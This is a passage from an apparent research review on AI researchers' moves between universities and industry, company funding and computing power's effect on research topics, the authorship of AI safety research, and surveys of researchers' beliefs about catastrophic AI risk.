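The American research funding cuts of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain the moves measured so far, because the payroll records end in 2021 and the survey of new PhDs ends in 2024. The Trump administration cancelled many grants in 2025. Its 2026 budget request proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, by more than half, but Congress rejected a cut of that size.

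Cuts like these could drive more people to companies, because professors lose the money for their laboratories and universities create fewer posts for new PhDs. Later, the cuts could reduce the number who go to companies. If universities admit fewer doctoral students in 2026, companies will have fewer graduates to recruit in the early 2030s. The first sign of either effect should appear in the survey results for 2025 and 2026, but a rise in the company share could mean either that companies had become more attractive or that universities had stopped hiring.

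### What happens to the students of professors who leave

Gofman and Jin also tested whether students suffer when their professors leave. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. For each university and year, they compared the share of AI professors who had left in earlier years with the number of founders among the graduates and the money their start-ups raised. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for changes over time that affected all of them.

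Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated had the clearest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in these departures, a typical amount of variation between universities and years, was associated with about 5 per cent fewer AI founders and 20 per cent less early funding per start-up, a drop of about $1.66 million. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect. The average university produced only two AI founders every three years, so the decline in their number amounts to very few people, but the loss of funding is more substantial.

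Gofman and Jin attribute the effect to students learning less about AI. Most of the affected students would have enrolled after the professor left, whereas those who overlapped with the professor had a chance to learn something first. The effect was also stronger when the professor specialized in deep learning, and it was stronger among master's and doctoral students than among undergraduates.

A university in general decline might lose both professors and ambitious students without one loss causing the other, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern. Founders of other kinds of information technology start-ups from the same universities did no worse, and departures did not reduce the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships. However, a problem confined to a university's AI group, such as poor management, could still have driven out professors and left students worse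 prepared.

The results come from students who graduated before large language models became a business, and who had far fewer online courses and no AI tutors. Today, a professor's departure may matter less for learning standard techniques but more for research training, since experience with the newest methods is increasingly found inside companies.

### Professors with two employers

Seventy of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's sample kept their university posts. Yann LeCun, for example, became the first director of Facebook's AI laboratory while remaining a professor at New York University. Others take leave for a few years. Imas, Jones, Korinek and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman are on leave from their universities.

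Second jobs have become more common among AI academics. Between 2001 and 2016, 9.9 per cent of them held more than one job, compared with 11.5 per cent between 2017 and 2021, while the rate for scientists overall did not change. The share of AI academics' earnings that came from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent between the same two periods. The true figures are higher, because the payroll records that Akcigit and colleagues used leave out consulting fees.

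The argument for dual affiliation is that it lets a university keep a professor it would otherwise lose. Students may gain access to computers, data and internships, and the professor can continue publishing. Miserocchi and colleagues cite research by Yue (2024) suggesting that professors who collaborate with companies may continue to produce high-quality work.

Critics worry most about teaching. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington calls the loss of professors to companies a tragedy of the commons. Each company gains by hiring a professor, but together they reduce the supply of new experts they all depend on. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* similarly argues that professors who leave will still innovate but will no longer train the next generation.

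How far this criticism applies to dual affiliation depends on how the professor divides the week. A professor who spends one day at a company can still supervise a full group of students, but one who spends four days there may take no new students while holding a post the university could have given to someone else. Gofman and Jin's main estimates combine complete and partial departures, so they do not show how much keeping a university post reduces the harm to students.

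### After the move, and the way back

Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers who left American universities were still in industry five years later, so at most about 30 per cent had gone back. Taking leave makes it easier to return because the university holds the post open. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud and returned in 2018.

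People who resign their posts have a harder time returning, partly because universities hire based on publications. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers published about 65 per cent fewer papers than colleagues who had moved between universities, after adjusting for the gap between the two groups before the move. They obtained about six times as many patents, but universities rarely give a patent as much weight as a good paper when choosing a professor.

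Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar decline using different data. Five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers published 46 per cent fewer AI papers and 65 per cent fewer papers in other areas of computer science than people who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, equal to a fifth of the papers at NeurIPS 2025. The estimate is rough because researchers who joined the companies had been publishing unusually fast just before they moved, perhaps to attract an offer, and might have slowed down anyway.

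The evidence on the quality of researchers' work after they move to companies is mixed. In 2021, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose after the move, but the gain faded with time. The 2026 review *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* reports that a larger follow-up, covering 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their papers became. Here, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on.

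Miserocchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who joined the six large companies produced more AI papers among the most-cited tenth, though fewer in other areas. The results may differ because the six companies have some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, while the follow-up covered industry as a whole. Companies may also let researchers publish only their stronger results, in which case their papers would decline more than their discoveries.

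### Europe and China

Europe has similar complaints but fewer figures. Axios reported in 2018 that Silicon Valley companies were raiding British universities for AI specialists, much as they did American ones. SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation* says companies attract researchers mainly through higher salaries, better career prospects and data that academics cannot obtain. It adds that the financial sector increasingly competes for the same graduates. It also says that returning to European universities, which judge candidates largely by their publications, is difficult, as the American data on falling output would suggest.

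When researchers leave universities for companies, Europe may be more likely than the United States to lose them from its research community altogether. An American professor who joins Google often stays in the same city and can still teach a course. Europe has few frontier companies of its own, so a European professor who wants to work on the largest models has fewer chances to do so without moving abroad.

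The career data for China are too thin to support a comparison. Miserocchi and colleagues use profiles from an online professional network, and only 3 to 6 per cent of their matched researchers are from China, although it had about 40 per cent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025. Gofman and Jin covered only North America, and the payroll records cover only the United States. In the small group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, half of the ten who moved to China became professors, which hints that Chinese universities can still compete for such people. Since Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, a spell at a company that restricts publishing would be especially damaging for anyone who hoped to return to a university.

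## How company money and computing power affect the choice of research topics

AI papers with company authors cover a narrower range of topics than other AI papers. At four leading universities, large technology companies have funded more than half of the AI professors who disclose their funding. Neither fact shows that companies change what researchers study. A company that wants research on language models can hire or fund people who already work on them, or it can draw in people who would otherwise have studied something else. Most studies compare papers or people without following them over time, so their results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

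A company can change the field even if it only funds professors who already work on the topics it wants. If it pays for five more doctoral students in a computer vision group, the professor's topic stays the same, but five young researchers who might have chosen other subjects train in computer vision.

### Researchers on company payrolls

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020 into more than 550 topics. They then measured the diversity of these topics in several ways. One measure, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of how evenly papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are:

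D = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of papers on two topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them (small if they often appear in the same papers), and the sum covers every pair of topics. Suppose a field consists of vision, language and symbolic logic, with a distance of 0.2 between vision and language and 0.8 between logic and each of the others. If each topic has a third of the papers, D is 0.20. If vision and language grow to 45 per cent each and logic shrinks to 10 per cent, D falls to 0.11.

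Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without one. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. They had more papers on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and fewer on health, ethics, law and methods other than deep learning.

The evidence that companies narrowed the whole field is weaker. Topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off around 2017, while companies' share of the research almost doubled over the decade. If companies were the main cause of narrowing, diversity should not have risen during the first half of that period. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, but only five of their 18 estimates show that companies had a significantly narrower range of topics at the 5 per cent level. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest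 organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which could have influenced their topics, but they may just prefer the same popular subjects.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* examined about 9,250 papers that came with code and found that joint university-company teams covered much the same narrow range of topics as company teams. It concludes that adding a company author moves a paper towards industry's interests. The comparison cannot show this, because professors who already work on commercially useful topics are more likely to find company co-authors.

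Jurowetzki and colleagues followed researchers' careers and found that those working on deep learning were much more likely to move to a company. This selection would concentrate company papers on deep learning even if nobody changed topic after moving. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many researchers who had moved said they were still doing essentially the same kind of research. However, people may overstate how consistent their careers have been, and these interviews took place before companies tightened their rules on publishing.

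The best evidence that companies influence researchers' choice of topics comes from Miserocchi and colleagues, who compared researchers who joined large companies with tenure-track academics. Those who joined companies published 46 per cent fewer AI papers and 65 per cent fewer papers in the rest of computer science. Someone who would otherwise have written ten papers of each kind would write about 5.4 on AI and 3.5 on other subjects, so AI's share would rise from 50 to 61 per cent. Some of these researchers may have planned to concentrate on AI anyway, and they may have done other work that their employers did not publish.

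### Company funding for university researchers

An affiliation shows who employs a researcher but not who pays for the research. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 large technology companies. The percentages below leave out professors who gave too little information.

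| Professors | Grant or award from one of the companies | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last column includes doctoral fellowships and any past job, so a professor who spent one summer at Microsoft as a student counts. Funding information was missing for 118 professors. If none of them had received a company grant, the 52 per cent would fall to 29 per cent, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73 per cent.

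Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise that most researchers who write about AI ethics receive company money. But these researchers received grants at the same rate as AI professors in general, so the figures are not evidence that companies single out potential critics for funding. Companies were more visible at events. All but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company.

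Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with that of the tobacco industry, which had spent more than $130 million on outside research by 1986. Much of that research had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking, and one project studied whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. A funder can therefore draw attention away from a question without falsifying any results. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents from technology companies and say they cannot prove intent. They also did not check whether professors changed topic after receiving a grant.

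*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded about 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes leave funders out. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers.

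Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of research. Their ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of their references, compared with 75 per cent for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72 per cent for papers with no acknowledged funding. The two-point gap between company and public funding is too small to suggest that company funding in particular narrows that range. Gnewuch and Ruas also call company-funded papers insular because they cite one another more than other papers cite them, but by the same measure the other two groups favour their own papers even more.

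Company-funded papers attract more attention, with a median of 86 citations compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding. They could therefore influence the topics chosen by researchers who never receive company money. But the type of funding explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in citations. The paper gives 13.3 per cent because it mistakes the correlation, 0.133, for the share of variation explained.

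*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* treats every language-processing paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. This covers 27.65 per cent of its 58,687 papers, while 2.68 per cent have only company authors. It defines a conflict of interest as owing others impartial judgement while having an interest that tends to interfere with it, whether or not one acts on that interest. The 27.65 per cent therefore measures the opportunity for bias rather than actual bias. It also misses professors who have a company grant but list only a university as their affiliation.

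The study did not test whether papers with company authors differ in topic or results. It cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies without industry money. It suggests looking for similar effects in AI by comparing researchers' publications before and after they join a company. It also recommends that the main language-processing association require authors to declare conflicts of interest when they submit a paper.

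### Computing power, models and data

The resources companies control can also affect which topics researchers choose. Klinger and colleagues discuss the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had more data and graphics chips designed for video games. Because universities have much less of this hardware than companies, a university researcher may give up on a question that costs too much to study, even if no company has discouraged it.

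This effect is hard to measure. *Towards Industrial Convergence* looked for code in CUDA, a language for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. CUDA made up about 5 per cent of the programming languages used by joint university-company teams, compared with about 3 per cent for both university teams and company teams. The higher figure for joint teams could mean that company partners give academics access to better hardware, but the figure for company teams was no higher than for university teams, so CUDA is probably a poor indicator of computing power.

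Data can be as hard to obtain as hardware. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies keep detailed records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, while outside researchers rely on news reports and limited collections of old conversations. Partnerships with companies sometimes give universities better access, but they often require the company's approval before publication. Abdalla and Abdalla note that critics may have to accept a conflict of interest to get access to a company's systems.

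None of these studies shows how researchers' topics change when they gain or lose access to computing power. A public computing centre could test this by using a lottery to allocate computing time among qualified applicants, then comparing what the winners and losers studied afterwards.

### The case for company involvement

Companies pay for work that universities could not afford, and this work may add to other research instead of replacing it. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers work on language models and 60 on other topics. If a company pays for 50 new posts in language models, the share working on other topics falls from 60 to 40 per cent, although nobody has left them. If the company instead persuades 20 of the 60 to switch to language models, the share also falls to 40 per cent, but other topics lose a third of their researchers. Measures of diversity based on shares, such as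 the Rao-Stirling index, give the same result in both cases.

Researchers may also settle on the same topics because the methods work. Zhao and colleagues found that university and company papers converged after technical changes, and that ideas flowed in both directions, so companies were not simply imposing their topics on universities. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the diversity in university research may come from inertia, or from academics lacking the skills and equipment to use newer methods.

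Deep learning's central training method produced few practical results for decades, which is a reason to continue research on less successful approaches. A single company has little reason to support such work, because its competitors would share the benefits. The success of deep learning can explain why researchers adopted similar methods, but it explains less well why company papers pay less attention to health, ethics and law, where deep learning also raises many questions.

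### Who writes safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts this research very broadly. The table shows the number of English-language articles with at least one author from each country, and each country's share of the most-cited tenth of articles.

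| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 4% |

China's yearly output grew by 365 per cent over the period and that of the United States by 66 per cent. Even so, China's share of safety articles is smaller than its share of all AI publications, which is 17.8 per cent in Stanford HAI's data. The American share of safety articles is almost three times the country's 7.3 per cent share of all AI publications. Differences between the databases may explain some of this, and ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

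ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research, and put the American share at 30 per cent. The apparent fall to 21 per cent in the newer count is probably not real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 articles, which is more than the newer count found, even though the two periods share five years and American output was growing. ETO's data or its method of identifying safety articles must have changed.

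Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers than ETO's average of about 94 Chinese papers a month. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted only technical work on the safety of the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous half-year, many from 11 research groups.

State bodies also take part in Chinese safety research. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* describes work by three groups on the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent: Tsinghua University with the company Ant Group, the Beijing AI Safety Institute, and a state-linked academy with two universities. These examples are too few to show whether the state or companies have more influence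 over research topics.

Companies write few of the papers that ETO's broad definition counts as safety research. The top company has 363 articles, fewer than Carnegie Mellon (646) or Tsinghua (588). Its name is missing from the table, but it is almost certainly Google. The ten companies with the most articles account for at most about 3 per cent of the total, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them.

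*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026. It identified 2,328 safety papers, whose share of all papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Among the companies that train the most capable models, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most 10 per cent of the total. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. Philanthropy also has influence, with 120 papers crediting Open Philanthropy as a funder.

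In Strauss and colleagues' data, which cover five companies and six American universities from 2020 to March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

### Safety topics at companies and universities

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Their results can be compared with the conference count, but the categories match only roughly and some of the conference papers are by the same companies.

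| Topic | Three companies, 2022–2024 | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback and similar methods | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given bad behaviour for study) | 1% | 0.2% |
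| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | 2% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 0% | 0.4% |

The companies' largest topic, training with human feedback, is also the one that most improves their products, because it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study model organisms or interactions between AI systems, and warned that both might progress slowly without outside funding. But conference authors have also written very little about model organisms and control, so company incentives cannot be the only reason these topics are neglected. Much safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, which the conference count leaves out.

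Interpretability is the largest topic at the conferences, perhaps partly because computing power is limited. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve its methods without the largest models, which suits it to universities.

The division is sharper in research on ethics and bias, which is far more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers in their data for words connected with the use of AI in practice. The shares below are their counts divided by each sector's total number of papers.

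| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| False statements and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives and a focus on catastrophic risks lead companies to neglect harms from products already in use. The figures only partly support this. The share of papers on factual and coding errors, which make a product less useful, is twice as large at companies as at universities. Companies write relatively little about medicine and finance, but only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the finance papers concern safety. Many of the others may apply language models in those fields, which universities with medical and business schools have more reason to do.

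All these counts cover only published work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated safety's share of the research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind list on their websites, but a commenter objected that companies rarely publish the work that improves their best models. Safety can therefore make up a larger share of a company's publications than of its research. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also keep some safety work private, because it could help competitors or show attackers how to get round a model's defences.

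## What researchers believe about advanced AI, by employer and by region

Company and university researchers give similar answers when surveys ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the largest survey to ask for a probability, the median answer was 5 per cent in both groups. Answers differ more by region, especially on timing. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expect AI to outperform people at every task much sooner than those with a first degree from North America do. The views of researchers at frontier companies are less clear, because the large surveys do not separate them from other company researchers.

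The catastrophe in these questions is usually human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI much more capable than today's. Researchers often call this possibility "existential risk". The term "advanced AI risk" also covers lesser catastrophes.

### Two large surveys

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team ran it from University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people with papers posted on arXiv since 2020 and analysing 4,260 responses. The sample is broader than the author list of a top conference because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

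Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked for universities or research organisations and 23 per cent for companies or government bodies. A quarter worked in the United States, 29 per cent in the European Union, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. The low Chinese share is a weakness, because more than a quarter of NeurIPS 2022 authors were already at Chinese institutions. The questionnaire was only in English, which may have put some people off.

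The UCL team's main question on risk was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, assigning up to three categories to answers that mentioned several worries. Malicious use was the most common worry, mentioned in 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent, or roughly 125 people, mentioned existential risk. Respondents were positive about AI overall, with 87 per cent saying its benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9 per cent saying the risks are greater.

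The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk depends on how the team divided the categories. The team counted three related worries separately: keeping AI under control and aligned with human values (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 per cent) and the loss of human agency (1.0 per cent). The four categories add up to 10.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. On a broad definition, between 4 and 10 per cent of respondents named something related to advanced AI risk.

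Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers for probabilities instead in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or in a leading machine-learning journal. They received 2,778 responses. The journal version of their paper appeared in October 2025.

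Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives the exact wording and the averages on its web page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

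| Outcome | Median | Mean | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans fail to control advanced AI, with the same result | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes the same result within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Respondents also gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, which is inconsistent because the first is only one form of the second. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different groups, but both groups were large and randomly assigned, so the wording probably caused the difference.

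AI Impacts and its collaborators asked similar questions in earlier surveys, in 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on another from 2019.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. Since forecasts can change so much in little more than a year, the 2023 answers may be a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 it still listed the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

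### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent do not conflict

The UCL figure is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, whereas the figure from Grace and colleagues is the median probability respondents gave.

Suppose that every member of a university department thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 90 per cent chance of flooding the internet with false information. They all worry more about the false information, because it is much more likely and has already begun. None of them would put existential risk first in answer to the UCL question, but in the other survey their median probability of extinction would be 5 per cent.

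Both teams' results are easy to overstate. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3 per cent of researchers put extinction first. They call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but the rest don't necessarily consider extinction a negligible risk. The other team's 5 per cent median shows that many researchers think the danger is real, though it doesn't measure whether they would deal with it before anything else.

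In the 2023 survey, 54 per cent of respondents thought that giving advanced AI the right goals was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But 39 per cent thought that working on it today was as valuable as working on other AI problems, and the rest were evenly split over whether it was more or less valuable.

Surveys that asked other questions got different results. In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 36 per cent of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. In another, from 2023, 17 per cent of 216 computer science professors were pessimistic about where AI would end up. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, and 21 per cent were mainly positive. The samples differ too, but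 a journalist could support a report that researchers are alarmed, or that they are calm, just by choosing which question to cite.

### The dispute over methods

Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to Grace and colleagues' questions. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind Grace and colleagues' survey focuses on existential risk.

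The criticism of the forecasts has some merit. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 but the automation of all occupations an even chance only by 2116, although the two events are almost the same. People asked to name a year for a given probability expected HLMI in 17 years, and those asked to give a probability for a given year expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues report these inconsistencies themselves and warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide.

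Their survey also covered other kinds of risk. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, and false information caused the most, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When the UCL team gave respondents a list of possible harms, disinformation was among the three they chose most often. The surveys therefore agree fairly well where their questions are similar.

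People who type "5 per cent" also may not mean it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. This is a reasonable answer for researchers, who work with probabilities, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

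AI Impacts objects to the UCL sample, saying that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6 per cent. The 4 and 7.6 per cent figures differ because the two teams count responses at different stages. The table gives both surveys' response rates as a share of all the addresses each team wrote to.

| Stage | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
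|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Counted as respondents | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

AI Impacts' response rate of 15 per cent excludes 1,607 addresses that did not work. Its rate is two to three times as high as UCL's at every stage. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent at least four reminders, while the UCL team paid nothing and sent two. The UCL team also dropped a fifth of the completed surveys, apparently because those respondents had not ticked the consent form.

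AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team did not explain clearly how it chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper by O'Donovan and colleagues gives more detail. The team drew its authors from 43,325 articles in four arXiv categories over about four years, but it does not say how it selected those articles. The four categories must have held many more, since Maganur and Kejriwal found 12,520 papers in the AI category for 2021 alone.

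The response rate was 15 per cent, and researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, so the result did not depend on people with a strong interest in the subject.

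Researchers who dislike such surveys may still have declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined why, but only 12 replied. Two said they declined partly because of the consequences they expected from this kind of research. One of them feared that it would help campaigns to slow AI down or draw attention away from present problems.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is the better source on the probability of catastrophe because it has the higher response rate and a clearly defined population. The UCL survey is more useful for learning what worries researchers name unprompted, and it covers a much wider group of researchers than those at the top conferences.

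### Company and university researchers

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave nearly the same probability of disaster whoever employed them. The table gives the median answers Grace and colleagues report for each group. The last column combines the three questions on extinction or disempowerment, and the others come from the question about the long-run effects of HLMI.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
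|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12.75% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Universities | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| First degree elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, but no less worried about extremely bad ones. Equal medians can hide real differences because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 30 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of another gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, both groups could have a median of 5 per cent.

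In the UCL survey, researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar proportions of both groups thought that most people do not understand the risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

| Greatest worry | Companies | Universities and others |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on jobs | 9% | 7% |
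| Hype | 7% | 4% |
| Environmental damage | 0% | 2% |

The differences over hype and the environment are probably real, but the difference over jobs may be due to chance. At most about 850 of the people who answered this question worked for companies, and with a group of that size, chance alone would produce a two-point gap about one time in twenty. With some 50 categories to compare, two or three such gaps should appear even if the groups held identical views.

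Company researchers may worry about hype, which their employers are often accused of spreading, because they see their products' faults and have to meet the expectations that advertising creates. Employer made less difference to researchers' concerns than whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities, was inevitable. Of those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10 per cent named hype, compared with 2 per cent of those who did. For existential risk and alignment, the figures were 1 and 5 per cent.

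University and company researchers gave similar answers to one question that directly affects company profits. Forty-seven per cent of university researchers and 43 per cent of company researchers said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train models on text and images. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often each group named existential risk, so their survey cannot confirm the equal medians that Grace and colleagues found.

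Company researchers are scarce in both samples. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not, and found that company researchers were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women and highly cited researchers also responded less often. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, while citation counts made little difference to views on extinction.

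"Company" is also a broad category, covering both a data scientist at a bank who once published a conference paper and an engineer training the newest model at OpenAI. Both surveys sampled people who had published papers, so they missed the many people at frontier companies who do not publish.

### Researchers educated in Asia, Europe and North America

The regional gap in forecasts first appeared in the 2016 survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, divided respondents by where they took their first degree. The table shows how many years each group expected before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do the work.

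| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 30 | no figure in the text | 74 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

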